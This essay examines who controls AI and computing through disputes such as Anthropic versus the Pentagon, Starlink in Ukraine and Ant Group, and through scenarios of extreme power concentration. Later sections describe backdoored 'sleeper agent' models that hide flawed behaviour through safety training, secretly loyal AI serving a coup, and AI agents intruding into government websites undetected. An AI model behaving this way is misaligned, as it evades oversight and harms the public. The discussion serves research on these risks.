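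Websites may have thought a large supplier more likely to obey the law, or better able to pay penalties if it didn't. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, the group regulators watched most closely. At first, less data went to third parties, which was the point of the law, but a larger share of it went to the firms that already had the most. The law might therefore seem a success to someone worried about the first of the five steps but not to someone worried about the fourth.

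### If the investment boom collapses

An AI crash would hurt the companies that have spent the most, but Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that it could still increase concentration. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he compares AI with the American railways and warns that dominant firms could absorb their failing rivals unless regulators act first.

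The railways do fit. After the panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised and merged many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the mileage. The track was still useful, but fewer people set the price of shipping grain.

The same could happen to AI companies that depend on borrowed money or new investors. Synergy's analyst expects many of the new cloud companies to struggle to make a profit and predicts consolidation even without a crash. Google or Microsoft could then buy half-built data centres cheaply, using profits from advertising or office software.

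Yet a bust could also hurt the largest firms. Spending on data centres now consumes most of their operating profits, according to Epoch, and if demand for AI collapsed they would own the most idle chips. Outsiders also sometimes buy the assets of failed firms. Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cable around the world, went bankrupt in 2002 with more than 20 billion dollars of assets on its books, and a state-linked company from Singapore bought a majority stake for 250 million dollars. Cheap fibre from the telecoms bust later helped young internet companies grow.

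Chips become obsolete much faster than railway track or optical fibre. If a company bought a bankrupt rival's chips in 2028, newer ones might outclass them within a few years, and it would soon have to spend heavily again. That favours buyers with a steady income from other businesses, a description that fits the present leaders better than any newcomer. Merger law could keep the leaders from buying, but a judge may hesitate to block a sale if the only other bidder would not use the building for computing.

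## Cases in which owners, customers and governments fought over computing

The owner of a data centre or a model does not necessarily decide what it does. To find out who is in charge, Dahl advised looking at what each party wanted and what happened when they disagreed. In recent years, companies have cut off customers, governments have attacked companies, and some governments have directed the systems themselves, so there are enough public disputes to apply his method.

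### Suppliers that cut off their customers

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Such sanctions forbid American companies to serve the person named. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the company had never suspended its services to the court. But Microsoft also referred in a statement to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and it is still unclear whether Microsoft or the court closed the account.

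Microsoft owned the International Criminal Court's mail system, but the US government decided what happened to one man's mailbox. The rest of the court kept working. Microsoft then lost business over the decision. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company that the German government owns.

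In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft employees were already protesting against the company's work for the Israeli army. Seven weeks after the report, Microsoft switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services under its terms of service, which ban mass surveillance of civilians.

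Microsoft said it had checked its own business records but had not looked at the unit's files, because it respects customers' privacy. A cloud company that keeps this promise may depend on journalists to learn how customers are using its machines. The unit seems to have kept the recordings. The Guardian reported that it moved them within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance probably continued after Microsoft ended its own part in it.

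Suppliers can also refuse customers for commercial reasons. Programmers use Cursor to write software with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes a rival AI developer, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Anthropic had done much the same in June 2025 to Windsurf, a similar program that OpenAI was trying to buy. Cursor offers models from several companies, so its users can switch to another, though some may prefer OpenAI's and leave. OpenAI can therefore hurt Cursor, but it can't set Cursor's prices or choose its features.

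Musk had far more power over Ukraine's army, which had no comparable alternative to his satellite internet service, Starlink. Ukrainian troops used it to communicate and to fly drones after the Russian invasion of 2022. That autumn, Ukrainian sea drones that relied on Starlink lost their connection on their way to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in a 2023 biography of Musk that he had told engineers to turn off coverage there. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent request to turn it on. Isaacson accepted the correction.

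Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown around Kherson in late September 2022 that left Ukrainian troops without communications during an offensive and delayed the encirclement of a Russian position. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even by Musk's own account of Sevastopol, a businessman with no public office decided whether an attack on a fleet could go ahead, though he could not have ordered Ukraine to attack somewhere else. In early 2026 he used his control of the service to help Ukraine, when SpaceX and the Ukrainian government limited it to registered terminals, cutting off Russian units that had been using Starlink without permission.

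### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, is unusually well documented because it went to court. Day to day, the department controlled the computer. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down after delivery. Its conditions of use existed only in contracts, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

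In autumn 2025, the defence department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its conditions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department change supplier. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. A judge later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

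Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, giving departments that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that barred contractors from using Claude even for routine office work such as writing invoices.

The government had little leverage as a customer. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for the Congressional Research Service, Harris and Cho compare a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was $14 billion in February and passed $47 billion in May. The ban on contractors was a more serious threat. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds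 of millions or billions of dollars. Ordinary users, however, moved towards Anthropic, and on 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the department's negotiator emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached different conclusions. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, without first giving it a hearing, and that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

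The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The first law covers sabotage by an adversary. The majority of the appeals judges read the second as covering risks even without bad intent. They thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse instructions during an operation and that people could die as a result. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malice.

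The D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, which is close to asking who controls the computer. The government dropped its claim that the company could tamper with a deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A developer decides a great deal by training a model. But neither side in the California case disputed that each new Claude is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it, so the developer's influence depends on what the tests miss.

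Supporters of the designation say that the military cannot rely on a supplier with opinions about its missions. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a good reason to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to forbid a firm that sells the military boots from using Claude. The judge said the department was free to change vendors, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

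The department stopped using Claude more than a month after its own deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the matter who said that the military had still been using it a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. Claude was part of Maven, the data platform that Palantir runs for the Pentagon, and the analyst Lauren Kahn told the BBC that such tools are "not just plug and play". *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change did not hamper operations. Palantir sells the platform, so he has a reason to say this, but both accounts could be true if the replacement was slow to install and then worked well.

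It is less clear what the department gained in principle. OpenAI, one of the replacements, says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement with the department "safety theater". OpenAI's wording may leave the department more room. Or the department may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier arguing about them in public, which is roughly what the California judge concluded.

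The government succeeded most quickly when it restricted who could use a company's models. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce told Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, away from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Although the order covered only some customers, Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

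Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged them on 18 November to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. So far neither side has been able to impose its terms on the other. The department never got Claude without the two limits, and Anthropic has lost the department as a customer.

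### Other governments and other levers

China's government went much further with Ant Group. Ant was like the town's bank, but far larger. Its payment app, Alipay, recorded what hundreds of millions of people bought, and Ant used the records to decide who could borrow. By mid-2020 it had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan in consumer loans. It kept only about 2% of that on its own books, and other lenders, mostly banks, bore the rest of the risk.

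Ant was about to sell shares worth more than $34 billion, the largest such sale ever. On 24 October 2020, its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale. Regulators then made Ant reorganise under the rules for financial companies. In January 2023, Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%.

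Observers still argue about whether the authorities feared a lending bubble or wanted to punish the speech. Ant's lending did put other people's money at risk, but the timing makes it hard to believe the speech played no part. In either case, a company with the records, the models and the computers gave way almost at once to officials who had none of them. Ant could not move its Chinese customers abroad or lend without permission.

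American export controls on chips have had more mixed results. In October 2022, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia designed slower chips that just met the limits, and a year later the government tightened the limits to cover those too. In April 2025, the government restricted another version, the H20, then agreed in August to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15% of the revenue. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging their companies from buying it.

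The government controlled Nvidia's sales fairly well, but the evidence conflicts on whether this achieved its goal of slowing China's progress in AI. Chinese companies are short of chips, yet their open models have stayed close behind the best American ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls mostly help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a protected market. Supporters of the controls can answer that the Chinese models would have been better still with more chips. The H20 deal also suggests that a government can change its mind about what a control is for, since one meant to protect national security became, for a while, a source of income.

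Electricity gives a local authority some power over even the largest company. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator, in an emergency, cut the supply of large new users, those needing 75 megawatts or more. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would need roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, so the law would cover it. Texas has also paused approvals for data centres to join the grid. A pause can delay a company's plans by months, but the company can build in another state or install its own gas turbines. The pause gives Texas no control over what the chips compute, and it does not restrict data centres that are already connected, whose owners may benefit because their competitors have to wait.

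Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the European Union AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand a developer's documents, test the model, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

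On paper, this gives the Commission more power over a model than any supplier in these disputes had over its customers. But European businesses and ministries use the same models. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw one, Europeans would have to do without it, and the developer could threaten to leave first. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code on complying with the Act, which at least shows that large companies do not always do what the Commission asks. Fines are easier to use than withdrawal because they leave the service running.

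In the United States, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It encourages companies to adopt internal controls while they train models, name a team responsible for preventing unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg said this committee would be each company's own board. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a breach.

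Under the accord, the government can still intervene whenever it likes, but nobody took on a duty to do so when something goes wrong. That arrangement would also suit a president and a favoured company working together. Görgen, a critic of the accord, concludes that authority over the models has passed to the laboratories. That seems too strong, because the accord repealed nothing and the administration had shown in June that it could get a company to switch off its best models within days.

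The events that led to the accord raise a different doubt about the fifth step. OpenAI confirmed in September that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had got into websites of the Department of Commerce and of the agency that regulates American capital markets. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. While the intrusions went undetected, neither OpenAI nor the government was directing the agents in any useful sense.

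### Governments that direct the systems themselves

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and three fellow economists studied facial recognition in China, which private companies develop and local police buy. They matched 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

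It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most facial recognition technology where they expect the most trouble. Beraja and his colleagues therefore compared how the weather, which police cannot choose, affected unrest in different regions. People are more likely to protest in good weather than in a storm, but the same weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology. This suggests that the technology prevents some protests.

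This is some of the best evidence that a government can use computing to steer a population, and can do so without predicting what any particular person will do. People may stay at home because they expect a camera to identify them. The evidence is imperfect because regions that buy a lot of facial recognition may also police protests more heavily in other ways. The incidents also come from news reports, and journalists may report fewer protests where the authorities are strictest.

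The companies also benefited. After winning police contracts, they produced more software for both government and commercial customers and became more likely to export. One reason, suggested earlier in the same research programme, is that a contractor can train its software on the vast numbers of face images from police cameras and reuse what it learns. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, counts 201 Chinese deals to export facial recognition, compared with 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. Nothing in this research suggests a dispute, since the police could give the companies the contracts and data they wanted, and the companies could help the police reduce protests.

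In the Netherlands, people eventually forced the government to answer for a model that scored parents' claims for childcare allowance by their risk of error or fraud. The tax authority began using it in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials checked the high-scoring claims and could demand the whole allowance back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A family that had received €10,000 a year for three years might then owe €30,000.

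Dutch officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayments, and many lost savings, jobs or homes. The authorities placed more than a thousand children from these families in care, though people disagree about how many of those placements resulted from the debts. The highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. The parents' case got attention mainly because a lawyer, two newsrooms (Trouw and RTL Nieuws) and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The government, which had already promised each affected parent at least €30,000, resigned a month later.

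In the Dutch case, a repayment rule that treated small mistakes like fraud, and judges who accepted that rule, ruined families. Accounts of the case often focus on the algorithm, which made some families more likely to be checked, but officials had wrongly accused parents before it existed, and the repayment rule did not come from it. A perfectly fair model that selected the same number of people would have ruined just as many. The remedy was also slow and incomplete. Mark Rutte, the prime minister who resigned, won the next election and stayed in office until 2024.

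### A company with its own army

Technology companies today depend on states to enforce their contracts and protect their buildings. The East India Company, founded in London in 1600, did much of this for itself. Gautam Mukunda writes in a Bloomberg column that the company minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Its soldiers swore allegiance to the company instead of the Crown. The company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, then raised them during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money.

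The British state still absorbed the East India Company, which had conquered Bengal but needed a charter that only Parliament could renew. Mukunda dates the company's end to the Indian rebellion of 1857, after which Britain took over its lands and army. But Parliament had begun to tighten its control in 1773, when the company needed a public loan to avoid bankruptcy. In 1784 the government set up a board to supervise the company's rule in India, and in 1833 Parliament ended its remaining trade.

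The East India Company's history suggests that a government can recover power from a company far mightier than any AI developer, though this took 93 years from the grant of Bengal's taxes. It also shows that a state can win such a struggle without the public gaining power. The people the company taxed had no vote in the Parliament that took it over, and they exchanged one distant ruler for another. Mukunda fears that AI companies are already turning money into political influence, citing the more than $29 million that AI billionaires spent on a single congressional primary in New York. Unlike the East India Company, however, Anthropic had no army. It could refuse to let the Pentagon use its models in certain ways, but it could not respond with force when Hegseth blacklisted it.

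### A pattern and its exceptions

| Dispute | Lever | What the party under pressure could fall back on | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court prosecutor's email | US sanctions | A Swiss email provider | He lost the account and changed provider |
| Israel's Unit 8200 | Microsoft disabled services | Another cloud | The unit moved its data |
| Cursor | OpenAI gave notice | Other developers' models | OpenAI set a date to end access |
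| Ukraine's army, 2022 | SpaceX withheld coverage | Nothing comparable | One attack failed, and an offensive reportedly slowed |
| Anthropic | Blacklisting and export controls | Other customers | It kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon |
| Ant Group | Chinese regulators blocked its share sale | Nothing inside China | Its founder gave up control |
| Chinese AI companies | US chip export controls | Local, rented and smuggled chips | Few chips, but competitive models |
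| Dutch parents | Demands to repay benefits | Press and parliament | Ruin for many, then compensation |
| East India Company | Charters, loans and finally a takeover | Its army and its friends in Parliament | The state absorbed it |

The clearest pattern is that people and companies gave way when they had no alternative. Ukraine's army could not replace Starlink in the middle of an offensive, and Ant could not get a licence from anyone but the Chinese state. By contrast, Unit 8200 could move to another cloud, and Anthropic had customers who paid it far more than the Pentagon did. The model of performative power predicts this pattern. Market share predicts the results less well. Microsoft and Anthropic are among the largest suppliers in their markets, but neither could make the customer in its dispute behave as it wished.

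The suppliers also had less say than the governments. No supplier in the table made a customer do something new; Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX only refused service. Beijing, by contrast, got Ant to change its business and ownership, and police in China obtained technology that served their own aims. If this holds generally, the fifth step is weak as a claim about companies but much stronger as a claim about states that can give companies orders.

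Political institutions can also protect people who have no outside option in the economic sense. The Dutch parents had no other tax authority to turn to, but they eventually won because journalists in their country could publish and parliament could bring down a government. The East India Company lost even though it had an army and friends in Parliament, which was more of a fallback than Ant had. The effect of timing is also hard to separate from the effect of alternatives. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, and the dispute might have ended differently if Anthropic had been able to switch off its models on the first day.

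A bigger problem is that the table rates each party's alternatives with the outcome already known, which can bias the ratings. If Anthropic had run out of money in April, a historian would probably say that its other customers had never been a real alternative. A fair test would rate the alternatives before each dispute ended and then compare the ratings with the results. The table also has only nine rows, for disputes chosen because they were famous or made a good comparison. The pattern is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about the next dispute than for predicting who will win it.

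### Conflicts that stay hidden

Famous disputes are a biased sample of all disputes. Suppose a government makes 100 demands of technology companies, and the companies comply with 90 without telling anybody, fight the other 10, and win 5 of those fights. Newspapers would describe an even contest, although the government got its way 95 times.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that when both sides can see who would win, they settle to save the cost of a trial. The cases that go to court are therefore mostly ones whose result is hard to predict, and each side tends to win a fair number of them, however unequal their power is outside court. Anthropic's split result in two courts fits this pattern, but we can learn little from it about how often other suppliers have dropped a condition because an official phoned them.

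Some hidden conflicts come out years later. In 2007, the US government ordered Yahoo to hand over certain users' communications without individual warrants. Yahoo resisted in a secret court and lost, and the government asked the court to fine it $250,000 a day if it did not comply. The public learned about the proposed fine only in 2014, when judges unsealed the papers. A table like the one above would have left out this dispute if it had been compiled in 2010.

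Open punishment can also make later conflicts less likely to surface. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October 2026 that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* summarises their filing, which also warns that agencies could punish any company that falls out of favour. The officials, several of whom served in Democratic administrations, were writing in support of Anthropic, but the effect they describe is plausible whatever one thinks of the ruling. A smaller developer with one large government customer might see what happened to Anthropic and decide not to ask for any limits. With no dispute to study, an observer might take the developer's silence for agreement.

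During a public quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Department of Defense and NASA could not do without most of them. The government could legally take its business elsewhere when the contracts allowed, but SpaceX had an advantage because nobody else could launch the government's satellites and astronauts as often.

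The Anthropic case shows signs of the same dependence. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos models within weeks of declaring the company a risk, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to use one of them. The Pentagon kept Claude past its own deadline, during a war. It was eventually able to drop Claude because several other developers were willing to sell it something similar. If only one company had been able to supply such a model, the department would have had the same legal powers but much less freedom to use them, and there might have been no public dispute.

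## Scenarios and expert estimates of extreme concentration of power

The Pentagon could replace Claude with other companies' models, but no government has been able to replace its soldiers, officials and taxpayers in the same way. Rulers have therefore had to avoid demands that too many of these people would refuse. Some researchers fear that AI will learn to do these people's work and free rulers from that limit. This worry goes beyond the argument about data because it applies even to a ruler who cannot predict what any citizen will do.

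### Why rulers have needed people

In September 2026, Dean Ball set out the central worry in the first post on AI Futures, a blog by his team at OpenAI, where he gives his own views, not the company's. He argues that governments rest on force, which has always required soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy, all paid for by taxes on what people earned and produced. Power therefore depended on the cooperation of many people. Autonomous weapons could now replace the soldiers, AI systems could do much of the officials' work, and data centres could bring in the revenue. The public would then have little to bargain with, even in a country that still held elections.

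History supports the part about soldiers. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament. The KGB's special forces refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. The part about taxpayers is weaker, since governments have often taxed unwilling people. But they needed armed men who could also have refused to collect the taxes.

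Suppose a plot needs 1,000 helpers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing openly or warning somebody. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of helpers to 20, the chance rises to 82%. Real soldiers do not decide independently, because many obey when they expect the others to obey, which is how hated rulers have survived with large armies. The calculation therefore overstates how much the need for many helpers has protected us, but needing fewer would still make a plot easier.

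Dictators also have to choose between able subordinates and loyal ones, because a general who can win a war can also lead a coup. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay by a co-author of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, describes how AI could help them avoid this choice by monitoring officials more closely or replacing them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

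The announcement is evidence only of what a government hopes the software can do. Local governments began to withdraw Zero Trust in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. The essay's main objection is that AI systems still need a small staff of engineers and data scientists. If the 20 helpers in the plot are engineers who know that nobody can replace them, each might have a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that none of them refuses would then be 12%. The plotters would have much better odds than if they relied on 1,000 soldiers, but they would still probably fail. This protection would disappear if AI could also do the engineers' work.

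Today's inequalities are far less extreme than what these researchers fear. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* applies the term only when AI helps some people acquire power, others lose theirs, and the loss becomes entrenched. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction by the researcher Rose Hadshar, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

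### Coups with very few plotters

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe the most direct route to extreme concentration of power. They think a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy, and they identify three risk factors.

In one scenario, AI is openly loyal to a single leader. A president might replace soldiers and officials with systems that follow his orders and have no duty to the constitution. Such systems would have stormed the parliament in Moscow in 1991, which soldiers refused to do.

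Another scenario is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve him when he needs it. The army might then buy robots that pass every inspection and later take part in a coup. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested a simple version of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and this behaviour survived standard safety training. A secretly loyal model would have the much harder task of recognising, over months or years, chances to help its master that nobody had listed in advance.

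The third risk factor is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people or break into computers.

The East India Company needed about 260,000 soldiers to rule like a state. Mukunda suggests that AI companies might need fewer, given what drones have done in Ukraine. But a company would still have to build or buy the drones without its government noticing. An elected leader already has an army and can weaken the courts and legislature step by step. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) reports that almost 40% of the world's people already live in countries that are becoming more autocratic, so AI would only need to speed up a process that is already happening.

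A group that seized one country would still face several other states that have nuclear weapons and whose companies may have AI systems nearly as good as its own. To rule the world, the group would need a large enough lead in AI to disarm these rivals before they caught up. Such a lead is plausible only if AI improves extremely fast once somebody is ahead, for instance because AI research becomes automated.

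### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes a slower process that requires no plot. It compares AI with oil. Governments that get their revenue from oil often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing those citizens' work. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their revenue from AI to have equally little reason to invest in people.

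Suppose a government can train a school-leaver in a trade for £10,000, and the training adds £2,000 a year to her taxes for 20 years. The government gets back £40,000. If AI takes over most of the trade and the training adds only £200 a year, the government gets back £4,000 and loses money. AI would have made it rich enough to train her anyway, but it would need a reason other than tax revenue. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) makes the related point that democracy has been a historical exception and depended on unusual conditions that may not last.

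Political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that resources did not make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil revenue that foreign companies had previously kept. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy would depend heavily on who receives the money from it. A government that taxes several competing AI companies would still have to bargain with them, though not necessarily with its voters.

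Norway was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil, and it remained one. Drago and Laine accept this example and want countries to strengthen their institutions before AI makes most work unnecessary. The comparison with oil may understate the risk, because an oil-rich ruler still needs people as soldiers and police, and AI might replace them too. Citizens would then be like the café managers in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, who lose their bargaining power when head office no longer needs their knowledge.

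### When no one is in command

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without anyone taking it from them. They say that economies, governments and cultures serve human needs fairly well partly because these systems depend on people as workers, voters, taxpayers and audiences. As AI replaces people in these roles, the pressure to serve human needs weakens. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, companies that employ few people could use their profits to influence laws, and the new laws could make it easier to employ even fewer.

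In the town, the bank might let an AI system set its lending rules because a rival does so and earns more. The shops then use AI systems to negotiate with the bank, and the council uses one to draft its budget. Each choice to use AI makes sense to the people who make it. After 20 years, the directors still sign the accounts, but they cannot judge the systems' decisions, and their businesses would fail if they tried to make those decisions themselves. On this view, the slogan about controlling the computer is wrong, since even the owners have lost control.

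Someone whose AI system really serves her could ask it to warn her before she lost control and to suggest how to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a warning does not help if acting on it means losing to competitors who ignore theirs. The disagreement is therefore about whether people could agree to hold back, as countries have sometimes done with weapons or pollution. The paper is a theoretical argument and does not measure how far the process has gone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, likewise places concentration of power among the "systemic" risks, which no single person or group intends.

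In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a mixture of the two. In her scenario, America still holds elections, and the candidate who offers voters the nicest material benefits wins. A handful of oligarchs, who gained power without a coup, decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone believes. People are getting rich and go along with it.

### How the two arguments compare

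| | The argument about data | The argument about replacing people |
|---|---|---|
| What gives power | Records, predictive models and the compute to run them | AI workers and weapons, and the compute to run them |
| Over whom | The people a system scores, serves or watches | Everyone whose work or obedience a ruler used to need |
| What must be true first | The five steps, from recording life to directing the systems | AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, and obeys whoever gives it orders |
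| Who gains | Lenders, platforms, police and others who hold records | Heads of government or AI developers, or nobody if disempowerment is gradual |

A ruler with obedient machines would not need to know which citizens were going to protest, or to persuade them of anything, so the low scores in competitions to predict people's lives offer little reassurance here. The argument about replacing people depends instead on AI being able to reliably do work such as policing a hostile city, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

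The arguments are connected because the same chips can do both jobs. Suppose a government records everything that 50 million people write and say, at 10,000 words each per day. Someone who reads 200 words a minute for eight hours can read 96,000 words, so the government would need about five million readers. At the 2024 price of 7 cents per million tokens, and with a token at three-quarters of a word, a language model could read it all for about $47,000 a day. This leaves out the cost of making the recordings, and a model at that price would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would produce 50,000 false alarms a day. But a government that does not mind questioning innocent people could accept that, and it could then use records to control people that it previously had too few readers to use.

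Less advanced systems already do some of this. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) summarises a study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez of six systems for mass surveillance, predictive policing or the manipulation of information in democracies and autocracies. One of them reads car number plates for American neighbourhoods and businesses. The researchers looked at how such systems extend the reach of authoritarian practices, make them cheaper and hide who is responsible. The six cases show that the problem can begin without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, but we can't use them to estimate how common it is because they were chosen for looking worrying.

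### What the estimates measure

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought the first had a 60% chance, and the second a 50% chance given the first, would multiply 0.23 by 0.6 and 0.5 and get about 7%. The threshold of 25 matters too, because a ruling party with a central committee of 200 would not count if the committee had a real say.

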